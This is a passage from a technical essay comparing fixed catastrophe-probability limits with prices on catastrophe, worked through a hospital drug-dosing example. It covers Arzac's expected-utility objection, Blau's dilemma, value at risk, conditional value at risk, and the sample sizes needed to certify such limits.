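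*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) again treats catastrophe as a large finite penalty, but puts the penalty in the agent's beliefs. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, while the agent believes they could fall to a large negative value, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from trying anything new and sees a risk of great loss. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops too low, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that its own optimizing policy is never the first to cause an event that a short program can recognize. A short program can recognize a dose above 500 milligrams, but it may not be able to recognize a dose that is lethal only for patients with some obscure combination of conditions. A larger L also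 weakens the guarantee on learning, because the bound on lost reward grows with the square of L. The agent is an idealization that no computer can run exactly.

### Mistakes while learning

A method can also keep every intermediate policy within the limit while allowing some catastrophes during learning. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates a policy in the direction closest to the one that improves reward fastest, subject to a condition that controls the violation probability. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later one exceeds the limit by at most a small amount, which depends on the number of runs per update and any bias in the estimates.

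A limit as small as 0.0001 requires very precise estimates. Under the paper's formula, keeping the sampling error in the violation probability at 0.00005 over 1,000 updates, with a total failure probability of 0.05, takes about nine billion runs per update. If the policy is exactly at the limit, those runs contain about 900,000 catastrophes. The researchers trained their policies in simulation before using them on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They state that this implementation does not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

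Lu and Yi's guarantee likewise makes sense only if sampling does no harm. If the samples come from a simulator, the certificate applies to the simulator's transition probabilities, and a hospital would have to show separately that real patients respond the same way. Plaut and colleagues need neither a simulator nor prior knowledge of how patients respond, but they do need a nearly infallible pharmacist who is available throughout, a known class of rules that includes the pharmacist's, and a reliable measure of similarity.

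## A fixed limit or a price on catastrophe

A certificate takes the limit α as given, whether it covers one dose or a month of treatment. A hospital could instead put a price on each death and choose the dosing system with the lowest total cost. Economists and operations researchers argued about whether to use a limit or a price in the 1970s and 1980s, and machine learning researchers have taken up the question again. The choice hardly matters when every limit has a price that leads to the same system, but for some sets of candidate systems, a limit selects one that no price would.

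### When a limit implies a price

Each candidate system is a point on a graph with the catastrophe probability p on the horizontal axis and the average ordinary loss R on the vertical axis. The *frontier* is the lower edge of these points, which gives the smallest ordinary loss achievable at each p. The priced problem minimizes R + λp. We write λ for the price from here on because it does the same job as the multiplier and because we will soon use C to name a policy. Points with equal totals lie on a straight line with slope −λ, so the solution is the point where such a line, moved up from below, first touches the frontier.

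The frontier is *convex* if each further reduction in p costs more everyday accuracy than the one before. A sliding line can then touch it at any point. Take a frontier with

R(p) = 0.02 + 0.08(1 − 1000p)²

for p between 0 and 0.001. With a limit of 0.0001, the best system has an ordinary loss of 0.0848. The slope of the frontier there is −144, so a price of 144 should select the same system, and it does. The total is 0.0992 at p = 0.0001, compared with 0.1000 at both p = 0 and p = 0.0002.

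Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, state the general result that if the loss and the constraint are convex functions of the system's parameters and an optimal multiplier exists, the solution of the capped problem also minimizes the penalized objective at that multiplier. An optimal multiplier may not exist at the extremes. If R falls like the square root of p near zero, the frontier is infinitely steep at p = 0, and no finite multiplier selects a system that never kills. On a straight stretch of the frontier, every point is optimal at the same multiplier, so the multiplier doesn't single out the point at the limit.

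A hospital that sets a limit therefore also sets a price, even if unintentionally. In the example, one death counts as much as 144 patients who each get the worst everyday dose on the scale, far below the price of 1,000,000 in the dosing example. Any price above 160 leads to p = 0 on this frontier, so a hospital that states a price of 1,000,000 but accepts a limit of 0.0001 contradicts itself.

Lichtenberg and Zilberman (1990), in *Efficient Regulation of Human Health and Safety Under Uncertainty*, use this relation to calculate the price on risk implied by existing rules. They maximize economic benefits subject to a cap on a health risk, then tighten the cap slightly and calculate how much benefit is lost. One of their cases is parathion, an insecticide that can poison apple pickers. The rule in force required growers to wait 14 days between spraying and harvest. In the model for California,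 a 15-day wait balanced growers' lost revenue against workers' medical bills and lost wages. The rule was therefore about right if regulators gave no weight to pain or lasting nerve damage, and Lichtenberg and Zilberman infer that they had left these out.

They also found that the cost of safety varies by location. In Fresno County, where a banned pesticide had contaminated the drinking water, clean water cost about 2.5 times as much from rural wells as from urban systems. The cheapest way to meet a countywide risk limit was to set stricter standards in the towns. A uniform limit for hospitals is inefficient for the same reason. Suppose two hospitals of equal size both apply α = 0.0001, and their frontiers imply a price of 100 at the first and 1,000 at the second. Tightening the first hospital's limit by 0.00001 raises its ordinary loss by 0.001, while loosening the second's by the same amount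 lowers its ordinary loss by 0.01. The total number of deaths stays the same and patients get better everyday doses on average, but some of the risk moves from the first hospital's patients to the second's.

In the Fresno study, one more percentage point of confidence that the cancer risk was below its cap also added \$3–4 million to the cost.

### A policy that no price selects

Now suppose there are only three dosing policies to choose from:

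| Policy | Ordinary loss | p | Total at λ = 40 | Total at λ = 80 | Total at λ = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

B does at least as well as A only if the price is 40 or less, and at least as well as C only if the price is 120 or more, so B is not the best choice at any price. As the price rises past 80, the best choice switches from C to A. With a limit of 0.0006, however, B is the best choice, because the limit rules out only C, and B has a smaller ordinary loss than A.

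Limits can select every policy that prices can, and they can also select B, which prices cannot. If a policy minimizes R + λp at some positive price λ, no policy with the same or a smaller p can have a lower ordinary loss, because its total would then be lower too. Setting the limit at the minimizing policy's p therefore selects that policy.

Ramirez and colleagues consider this a drawback of penalties. They give the example of minimizing cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6, where cos(x) is 0.866. The penalized objective, cos(x) + c·sin(x), is concave for every coefficient c, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin(x) is 1 and violates the constraint. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where cos(x) is at its largest. Even the optimal multiplier of the constrained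 problem, about 0.58, gives π/2 when used as a fixed coefficient. A method that adapts its multipliers during training and adds a term for violations found the right answer at all eight constraint levels they tried.

They argue that a badly chosen coefficient is worse than a badly chosen learning rate because it changes the problem being solved, rather than just making the solution worse. Tuning the coefficient also takes time. In an experiment on making a neural network sparse, finding a coefficient that left about half of the connections took five full training runs, whereas a constrained method needed one.

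The criticism applies to a price on every unit of p. Ramirez and colleagues exempt a price on only the excess above the limit, which behaves differently. With a limit of 0.0006, policy C's excess is 0.0004. Any price above 150 per unit of excess then raises C's total above 0.08, so B wins and the price effectively works as a limit.

### Arzac's objection

Half a century earlier, an economist had looked at the same gap and blamed the limit. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, considers an investor who maximizes expected wealth subject to a cap on the probability of ruin, meaning wealth below some survival level. In a small example with two assets, three portfolios survive the obvious comparison, in which no other portfolio offers both more expected wealth and less risk:

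| Share in the first asset | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.12 |

With a cap between 0.55 and 0.75, the investor picks the middle portfolio. A coin toss between the other two also has a ruin probability of 0.55, and its expected wealth is 1.005. Arzac therefore calls the middle portfolio inefficient.

Policy B is in the same position. Assigning each patient to A or C by a fair coin toss gives the same p as B, 0.0005, with an ordinary loss of 0.06 instead of 0.08. A coin toss even improves on the solution in the example with sines and cosines. Choosing between the two ends of the interval with equal probability gives an average of 0.5 for both functions, which meets the constraint and is lower than the solution's 0.866.

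For Arzac, B is inefficient even if nobody is allowed to toss the coin. The total R + λp of a mixture is the average of the totals of its parts, so if the coin toss has a lower total than B, then so does A or C alone. Anyone willing to name a price, whatever it is, will therefore find that one of these two pure policies is better than B.

Arzac notes that Hugh Everett had used the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. Everett, who worked on multipliers for nonconvex problems, wanted to find the solutions in the gaps, whereas Arzac wants to exclude them. In finance the conflict often disappears. If the returns on all assets are jointly normal, with means above the survival level, every solution that a cap selects is efficient. No comparable condition guarantees a convex frontier for a neural network, although a model class rich enough to splice its members together has a nearly convex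 one.

### What expected-utility theory demands

Calling B inefficient assumes a price on catastrophe. Arzac also argues that a rational investor must have such a price, because a fixed α violates two axioms of expected-utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk. Three dosing policies are enough to show why, assuming that the hospital ranks every policy that exceeds the limit of 0.0001 below every policy within it, and ranks policies within the limit by ordinary loss.

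| Policy | Ordinary loss | p |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.0002 |

The hospital prefers X to Y because both meet the limit and X has the smaller loss. It prefers Y to Z because Z breaks the limit.

*Continuity* requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X combined with a small enough chance of Z is still better than Y. The hospital violates this because X sits exactly at the limit, so adding any chance of Z, even one in a million, puts the mixture above the limit and the hospital switches to Y.

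*Independence* requires that if X is better than Y, then a coin toss between X and Z is better than a coin toss between Y and Z. The two tosses differ only in what happens on heads, and on heads the hospital prefers X. But the toss between X and Z has p = 0.00015, which breaks the limit, and the toss between Y and Z has p = 0.0001, which meets it, so the hospital prefers the toss between Y and Z.

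Someone who accepts the axioms and cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin has very little freedom left. Arzac uses a theorem by Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory, according to which such a person must rank portfolios by

expected wealth + c × probability of ruin,

with c a constant, negative for anyone who dislikes ruin. The ranking has to be linear because mixing two portfolios averages both quantities, and independence forces the ranking to respect that average.

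The corresponding utility function equals wealth above the survival level and wealth plus c below it. With a survival level of \$50,000 and c = −\$20,000, a final wealth of \$50,001 has a utility of 50,001, and \$49,999 has a utility of 29,999. Losing those two dollars lowers utility as much as losing \$20,002 without crossing the survival level. This investor would give up exactly \$200 of expected wealth to lower the probability of ruin by one percentage point, however high that probability is.

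This is the same combined loss, expressed in money. A hospital that accepts the axioms and cares only about average ordinary loss R and catastrophe probability p must minimize R + λp for some λ.

Arzac argues that the function with the jump is a reasonable description of people. An investor above the survival level refuses every fair bet that carries a chance of ruin, but always puts at least a little money into a favourable bet. Below that level the investor seeks risk, which Markowitz had regarded as a defect. Arzac replies that gambling can make sense for people trying to reach subsistence, and cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors.

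The conclusion that α should not be fixed in advance applies to a hospital only if, like the investor, it accepts expected-utility theory. Arzac advises solving the problem for every α, discarding the inefficient solutions and then choosing from the rest. This is good advice for anyone whose limit was only a rough substitute for a trade-off. A fixed limit is also hard to defend as a statement of how bad deaths are, because it makes a rise in the probability of death from 0.0001 to 0.00010001 matter more than any improvement in everyday doses.

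A regulator's limit can instead be a rule about which systems a hospital may use, and a rule has to draw its line somewhere. Ramirez and colleagues have such rules in mind when they recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and penalties for soft preferences. They ask developers to decide which they are facing before choosing an algorithm. For the dosing system, one could ask the hospital whether it would accept a system with p = 0.00011 that halved everyday errors. If it would, it has a price on catastrophe and should work out what that price is.

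### When mixing policies is acceptable

If the hospital does hold to a limit of 0.0006, it should use B only if it may not mix policies. If mixing is allowed, the best choice is to assign each patient to policy C with probability 0.6 and to policy A otherwise. This mixture has p = 0.0006 and an ordinary loss of 0.052, well below B's 0.08.

Mixing only makes sense if the constraint is on an average over cases, such as deaths per patient. A limit on the size of a network is different because it applies to whichever network is used. If a device only has room for a network with half of its connections, tossing a coin between one with 25% and one with 85% does not help, since the larger one will not fit. Many of the requirements that Ramirez and colleagues discuss are like this size limit, and for them the constrained solution in the gap is the best available.

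Even if the hospital tosses the coin afresh for each patient, as any random mixture requires, some people will object. Under B every patient has a risk of 0.0005. With a fair coin toss between A and C, every patient also has a risk of 0.0005 before the toss, but afterwards half of them have no risk and the other half have a risk of 0.001. The software has the result of each toss, so a doctor who sees that policy C is about to dose a patient can't honestly say that the risk is within 0.0006. One can reply that the lottery was fair and that the patients as a group are better off for it. Whether this is good enough depends on whether the limit was meant to cap the death rate in the population or each patient's risk at the moment of treatment.

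The mixture meets the limit if the hospital calculates p before learning the outcome of the toss, but half of the treatments break the limit if it calculates p afterwards. The same happens with information that nobody created on purpose, such as the result of a medical test, where it leads to a well-known puzzle.

### Blau's dilemma

Free information should never make a decision-maker worse off on average, since they can ignore it. Decision theorists measure its value by the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI), which is the average improvement from seeing some data before deciding, and the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI), which is the average improvement from learning the truth. Normally neither is negative, and EVPI is at least as large as EVSI. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example with a chance constraint in which 0 > EVSI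 > EVPI, so seeing data made the decision-maker worse off on average, and learning the truth made them worse off still.

For example, a risky action might gain 10 and have a catastrophe probability of 0.05, exactly the limit, while doing nothing gains 0. Without further information, the action is allowed and the expected gain is 10.

Now a free test can show whether the true p is 0.1 or 0, which are equally likely. If the limit applies after the test, the action is allowed only when the test shows p = 0. That happens half the time, so the expected gain falls to 5, and the information has a value of −5.

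A weaker test reduces the expected gain by less. Suppose that when p is 0.1 the test detects the danger only half the time, and that it never raises a false alarm. It then raises the alarm in a quarter of all cases, and the action is forbidden in those cases. In the other three quarters, the chance that the danger is present falls to one third, so p is about 0.033 and the action is allowed. The expected gain is 7.5 and the value of the test is −2.5. This reproduces Blau's ordering, 0 > −2.5 > −5.

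These values leave out the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, which falls from 0.05 to zero with the perfect test and to 0.025 with the weaker one. The capped problem gives no credit for reductions below the limit. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of v, acting without a test is worth 10 − 0.05v and the perfect test with the limit is worth 5, so the test is an improvement for any v above 100. Someone who is rewarded for gains and held to a limit still has a reason to stay ignorant, but it does not follow that the limit makes the world worse.

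*Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) uses the example of a manager who must repair a structure whenever its probability of failure exceeds a threshold. A manager who considers the threshold too strict may turn down a free inspection, or even pay to prevent one. The paper also cites another researcher's account of an environmental clean-up that took few field samples to lower the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. The law can add to the temptation to avoid information, since it usually punishes people more severely for knowingly exposing others to a risk than for failing to notice it.

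Near the threshold, almost worthless information can have a large effect. In the example above, a test that moves the estimate of p from 0.05 to either 0.0499 or 0.0501 leaves the manager worse off by 5 on average, because half the time the result prohibits the action. Pozzi and colleagues also describe the opposite distortion. A manager whose estimate is 0.0501 is not allowed to act, so a test that moves the estimate to 0.0500 or 0.0502 with equal probability is worth 5, although it is just as uninformative. A developer whose dosing system seems to be slightly over the limit would have the same reason to pay for one more small study.

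A test can do harm when a limit applied after it prevents people from ignoring the result. The statistician David Blackwell proved that every expected-utility maximizer does at least as well with a more informative signal, provided that the permitted actions are the same whatever the signal. *The Value of Information* (Sulganik and Zilcha, 1996) shows that more information may do harm when the permitted actions depend on the signal. The paper also proves that more information cannot do harm if every action permitted after a vague signal is still permitted after any sharper signal that could have been blurred into it. Examples like Blau's break this condition because acting is permitted without the test but not after a bad result.

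### The replies to Blau

Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, defended them in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They described the two anomalies as results that Blau believed led to a dilemma. They also objected to the broader argument he built on the anomalies, which contrasted Bayesian decision theory with classical statistics and linked chance constraints to the classical side. They thought he had only hinted at these links. That may be fair, but the arithmetic of a case like the one above does not depend on which school of statistics is right.

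A second round of the debate was about whether a chance constraint can be restated as a utility function, in which case the value of information would behave normally. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, used such a function to derive the value of sample data for chance-constrained problems. LaValle (1987), in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"*, objected that the utility problem is not equivalent to the original one, so the normal value of information in the utility problem does not refute Blau. Jagannathan (1987), in *Response*, gave a counterexample to LaValle's claim that the utility function would have to be linear in one of its arguments.

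Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, reviewed the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate that the value of information remains difficult to explain within chance-constrained programming. This fits with Arzac's result. If no expected-utility maximizer ranks options the way a fixed limit does, then restating a problem in terms of expected utility removes the fixed limit.

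Hogan, Morris and Thompson attacked the method as a whole, comparing it with models that put a price on a shortfall by charging for its later correction. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) they called chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that the critics' simple artificial example was in error. In *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984), Hogan, Morris and Thompson considered this irrelevant and stood by their conclusions.

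### Applying the limit before the test

One remedy is to apply the limit to a whole plan before anyone knows the test result. A plan specifies an action for each result, and its catastrophe probability is the average over the results. In the example, the plan to act after either result has p = 0.05, which meets the limit, and gains 10. The perfect test is now worth 0 instead of −5. Its value can never be negative, because the plan that ignores the test is always permitted.

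The test can even become useful if there is also a bolder action that gains 15 and has twice the risk, so that its p is 0.2 after a bad result and 0 after a good one. Without the test, the bolder action has p = 0.1, which is over the limit, so the best permissible gain is 10. With the test, the decision-maker can take the bolder action after a good result and the ordinary one after a bad result. This plan has an overall p of 0.05 and an average gain of 12.5.

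This restores consistency, but many people will find the consequences unacceptable. After a bad result, the system still takes an action whose catastrophe probability is known to be 0.1, twice the limit. In a hospital, a blood test might reveal that a patient belongs to the group in danger, and the system would give the drug anyway because other patients have tested safe and the average risk is still within the limit. Few doctors would accept that. The remedy also works only for those who can commit to the plan, since after a bad result the hospital will be tempted to apply the limit again, which brings back the original problem.

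Applying the limit to a plan as a whole suits some decisions better than others. A regulator who approves a dosing system for a population is choosing a plan, and the certificate's limit on p already applies to an average over patients whose individual risks differ. Each patient will reveal something about their own risk when they arrive. If the limit is meant to protect each patient, it has to apply after that information is in, and the regulator then has to deal separately with the incentive to avoid tests.

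### What a limit has in its favour

The axioms and the puzzles about information count against fixed limits as a description of rational preference. Regulators and engineers still use fixed limits, for good reasons.

People can agree on a limit without agreeing on a price. One member of a hospital's committee may value a death at 100 units of ordinary loss and another at 1,000,000, and both may still vote for a limit of one death in 10,000 patients. On the convex frontier above, that limit implies a price of 144, so the second member has accepted a price far below their own. But a committee that had to settle the price first might never approve any system. With Lichtenberg and Zilberman's method, the committee can calculate the implied price afterwards and reconsider the limit if that price looks indefensible.

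A limit also stops a system from accepting extra risk in exchange for ordinary benefits. At a price of 80, a system that lowers the average ordinary loss by 0.05 can raise p by up to 0.000625, more than six times the limit of 0.0001, without increasing its total loss. Under the limit, no improvement in everyday doses can justify this. The difference is small at a price of 1,000,000, where ordinary loss hardly matters. It becomes important when the benefit is money or the number of customers served, which have no natural ceiling, because a large enough benefit then outweighs any finite price.

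Outsiders can check a limit, too. About 30,000 independent test cases without a lethal dose are evidence that p is at most 0.0001, and an auditor can collect them without knowing how the developer chose the system. A developer's claim to have used a price of 1,000,000 is much harder to check, because the auditor would have to know which other systems were available and how often each one kills. Ramirez and colleagues likewise value constraints because they make success auditable, but they add that a model may meet a constraint on its training data and break it on new cases.

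The incentive to avoid information remains, and Pozzi and colleagues suggest that incentives and penalties can reduce it. In the example with a gain of 10, suppose the manager must also pay a fine of 200 for each catastrophe. Acting without the test is then worth 10 − 0.05 × 200 = 0, and acting only after a good result is worth 5, so the manager wants the test. Any fine above 100 makes this test worth having, but if the action gained 1,000, the fine would have to be above 10,000. A regulator who does not know how much managers stand to gain cannot be sure that the fine is large enough, and would still need the limit to stop managers whom the fine does not deter.

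## What a yes-or-no event leaves out about severity

Before a hospital can limit or penalize catastrophes, it has to decide what counts as one. The catastrophe indicator then records only whether one happened, not how severe it was.

In the dosing example so far, one case could cause at most one death. Suppose instead that the system sets the concentration of a drug that a pharmacy mixes in batches, each for 1,000 patients. A case is now one batch, and the indicator is 1 if the batch kills anyone. System F fails on one batch in 10,000, and each failure kills one unusually sensitive patient. System G fails equally often, but each failure kills all 1,000 patients. Both systems have p = 0.0001, so both meet the limit. Over 10,000 batches, the pharmacy should expect one death with F and 1,000 with G.

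The same 30,000 test batches without a death would certify either system. A penalty of 1,000,000 on the event also fails to distinguish them, because it adds 100 to each system's average combined loss. A penalty of 1,000,000 per death distinguishes them, since it adds 100 for F and 100,000 for G. But the loss range then grows to about a billion, so Hoeffding's inequality requires a million times as many cases for the same accuracy.

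Nonfatal harm leaves the indicator at 0 and counts only toward the ordinary loss, which is at most 1 per patient. In the single-patient case, suppose one system permanently destroys the kidneys of one patient in 100 (a loss of 1) and has a loss of 0.05 on everyone else, while another injures nobody and has a loss of 0.06 on every patient. If both meet the limit on deaths, the capped problem selects the system that destroys kidneys, because its average loss of 0.0595 is slightly lower. Training can also create such injuries, because lowering a dose from just above the lethal level to just below it turns a violation into a success even if the survivor is badly injured.

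### Value at risk

Banks have long used a risk measure with the same gap. The *value at risk* at level α is the smallest amount that a loss exceeds with probability at most α. If a bank's daily value at risk at the 1% level is \$10 million, it loses more than \$10 million on at most one day in 100. Keeping value at risk at most v is therefore the same as keeping Pr(loss > v) at most α, which is a chance constraint. Basak and Shapiro report in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* that regulators have let large banks use the measure to set their capital reserves since 1998.

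Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Conditional VaR for General Loss Distributions*, object that value at risk cannot distinguish losses slightly worse than the threshold from overwhelming ones. Systems F and G are an extreme case, since both have a value at risk of zero deaths at the 0.0001 level.

A second objection is that a limit on the probability of any death can penalize diversification. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties for a sensible risk measure. One, *subadditivity*, requires that the risk of two positions together be at most the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk can violate it. Suppose a pharmacy limits the chance of any death to 0.0001, and a batch for 1,000 patients has a 0.00008 chance of going wrong and killing everyone who receives it. The batch meets the limit. If the pharmacy instead mixes two independent batches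 of 500, each with the same failure probability, expected deaths stay at 0.08 and the chance of losing all 1,000 patients falls from 0.00008 to about six in a billion. But the chance of at least one death rises to 0.00016, which breaks the limit. Value at risk is zero for each half but 500 deaths for the two together, so it is not subadditive.

*Proper Conditioning for Coherent VaR in Portfolio Management* offers a partial defence of value at risk when very large losses cause the violation. Traders usually know more about their own market than senior managers do, and using that knowledge to calculate value at risk may remove the violation. This would help the pharmacy only if someone could tell beforehand which batches were likely to go wrong.

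### Larger losses under a limit

Basak and Shapiro asked how an investor would behave if value at risk were a binding limit. Their investor maximizes expected utility, but final wealth must be at or above a floor with probability 1 − α. In their illustrations the floor is 90% of starting wealth and α is 1%. The investor can buy protection against any state of the market, but protection against worse states costs more.

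The best strategy divides the outcomes into three groups. In good markets, the investor behaves much like someone without a limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. The worst markets, with a total probability of exactly α, remain uninsured because protection against them costs the most. Paying for protection in moderately bad markets leaves less wealth in all the others, so losses in the worst markets are larger than they would be without the limit. Before the outcome is clear, the investor may also hold more stocks than an unconstrained investor would, hoping to get back to the floor.

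A hospital under a limit on p could face the same choice. Suppose that out of 10,000 batches, a rounding error kills one patient in each of two batches, and a misplaced decimal point kills all 1,000 patients in another. The hospital can afford either a check that eliminates the rounding error or enough antidote to reduce the deaths in the third batch from 1,000 to ten.

| Safeguard | Probability of any death per batch | Expected deaths per batch |
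|---|---|---|
| Rounding check | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Antidote | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |

Only the rounding check meets the limit, although it leaves expected deaths about 83 times higher. Similarly, a learning algorithm that minimizes R subject to p ≤ α will allow catastrophes where avoiding them would reduce everyday accuracy the most, regardless of how many people die in each.

The strength of this effect on real markets depends on the model. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg found that investors who manage value at risk tend to reduce market volatility but in some cases make extreme losses more likely. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that these move the investor towards insuring against the worst outcomes too, which lessens the problem.

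Basak and Shapiro recommend limiting the expected size of the shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices. An investor under this limit partially insures against the worst markets and ends up with more wealth in them than an investor with no limit.

### Conditional value at risk

The best-known measure that accounts for severity is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall. It is the average of the worst α share of losses. Suppose that out of 100 equally likely batches, 85 kill nobody, ten kill one patient each, and the other five kill 2, 3, 5, 10 and 40 patients. At α = 0.05, the value at risk is one death, and the CVaR is (2 + 3 + 5 + 10 + 40)/5 = 12 deaths. If the worst batch killed 400 patients instead of 40, the value at risk would still be one death, but the CVaR would rise to 84.

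Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made the measure practical to optimize. Writing H for the harm in one case, here the number of deaths, their formula is

CVaR_α(H) = min over w of { w + E[max(H − w, 0)]/α }.

Raising w by one unit adds 1 to the first term and reduces the second by about Pr(H > w)/α. These effects balance when Pr(H > w) = α, so the minimizing w is the value at risk. In the example, w = 1 leaves excesses of 1, 2, 4, 9 and 39. The average excess over all 100 batches is 0.55, and 1 + 0.55/0.05 is again 12. A learner can adjust w together with the system's parameters, so it does not have to find the worst cases first.

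A low conditional value at risk also guarantees a low value at risk, because the average of the worst losses is never below the smallest of them. It also rewards the pharmacy for splitting its batches:

| Arrangement, at α = 0.0001 | Value at risk | Conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| One batch for 1,000 patients | 0 deaths | 800 deaths |
| Two independent batches for 500 | 500 deaths | About 500 deaths |

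*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2019) argues that a limit on conditional value at risk can fail to restrain traders with limited liability, who can lose no more than their job and reputation. Suppose such a trader can take a position that costs nothing, gains 1 with probability 99.9% and loses 9 with probability 0.1%. The worst 1% of outcomes is then nine-tenths gains and one-tenth losses, and its average is zero. Multiplying the position by a million raises the possible loss to nine million but leaves that average at zero, so the limit never stops the trader. For options on the S&P 500 index, Armstrong and Brigo found such positions under some plausible market models and not under others. A limit on expected utility does restrain these traders if the utility function penalizes large losses more than proportionally. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints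 for limited liability operators* (2020) adds that limits on value at risk or conditional value at risk can also work if the risk manager reapplies them throughout the trading period and makes them strict enough.

The trick works only when gains can offset losses, as harmless answers can offset harmful ones in HC-RLHF. It does not work against a limit on the conditional value at risk of deaths, because the number of deaths is never negative.

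### The loss range returns

Averaging severity brings back the problem that the separate indicator avoided. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, quote a bound that Brown proved in 2007. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true conditional value at risk exceeds the sample estimate by at most

B√(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)),

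where B is the loss range. (The theorem assumes a continuous distribution, which the developer can arrange by adding a tiny random amount to each count of deaths.) For batches of 1,000 patients, α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, reducing this margin to one death takes about 205 billion batches. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the sample size grows with the square of B. The small α makes things worse, because only about αn cases fall in the worst share. Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, accordingly gives the ordinary statistical error as being of order B/√(αn). A million batches contain about 100 from the worst 0.0001, so the error is on the order of a tenth of the range, or 100 deaths.

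Pariente and Indelman also restate a bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller that contains the largest possible loss, b, explicitly. With ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), the conditional value at risk is at most

(1 − ε/α) × (sample average of the worst α − ε share) + (ε/α) × b.

The bound treats a share ε of all cases as if they caused the worst possible harm. If ε is at least α, it gives only the trivial bound b. For α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the developer needs about 150 million batches before the bound falls below b. Pariente and Indelman describe this bound as tighter than Brown's, but it is much looser when the worst share α is this small and the sample contains no deaths.

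Sharper bounds use the fact that harm is usually zero. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) replaces the range under the square root with the conditional value at risk itself, which is small for a safe system. If the sample contains no deaths, the zero-failure bound is sharper still. At most B patients die in any batch, so the conditional value at risk is at most pB/α, which the zero-failure bound limits to B ln(1/δ)/(αn). The table gives the number of batches without a death that each method needs to show, with 95% confidence, that the worst 0.0001 of batches average at most one death.

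| Method | Batches without a death |
|---|---|
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | 150 trillion |
| Brown | 205 billion |
| PAC-Bayesian paper | 112 million |
| Zero-failure bound and known ceiling | 30 million |

In the last two rows, the sample size grows in proportion to B rather than B², but it is still a thousand times the 30,000 batches needed to show p ≤ 0.0001.

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tightens these bounds for more moderate risks. The method sorts the losses in a calibration sample and uses them to divide the loss range into bins. The paper proves that, if no two losses are equal, every way of distributing a given number of future cases over the bins is equally likely. Treating each future loss as if it were at the top of its bin then gives a valid upper bound. In an image-labelling experiment with 200 calibration cases, the average gap between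 the conditional value at risk and its target was 0.082, compared with 0.325 for the best earlier method with a finite-sample guarantee. A method that relies on a large-sample approximation met the target in only 84% of runs, too few for its guarantee. But the highest bin extends to the largest possible loss, so even if the sample contained no deaths, the new method would count every future batch in that bin as 1,000 deaths.

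### Several severity levels

A compromise is to define several yes-or-no events instead of one. In *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002) similarly shaped the distribution of investors' profits and losses by limiting conditional value at risk at several confidence levels.

For the pharmacy, let K₁ be 1 if a batch kills at least one patient, K₂ be 1 if it kills at least ten, and K₃ be 1 if it kills at least 100. Each indicator has its own limit, ten times stricter than the one before. Each level gets a third of the total δ, so if the total is 0.05, ln(1/δ) becomes ln 60, or about 4.09.

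| Deaths in a batch | Limit | Batches needed if none fails | Failures allowed in 4.1 million batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.0001 | 40,900 | 366 |
| At least 10 | 0.00001 | 409,000 | 27 |
| At least 100 | 0.000001 | 4.1 million | 0 |

The strictest limit determines the size of the sample, and the developer can use the same batches for all three levels. The last column comes from the exact binomial method, and the developer has to fix these numbers before testing. Dividing δ by three requires only 37% more cases at each level. An uneven division can require fewer. If the strictest level gets 0.04 and the other two get 0.005 each, 3.2 million batches are enough.

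No batch can kill more than 1,000 patients, so the three limits also give a bound on expected harm. A batch with one to nine deaths counts as at most nine, one with ten to 99 as at most 99, and any larger failure as at most 1,000. In terms of the indicators,

H ≤ 9K₁ + 90K₂ + 901K₃.

Taking averages and inserting the limits gives

E[H] ≤ 9 × 0.0001 + 90 × 0.00001 + 901 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0027 deaths per batch.

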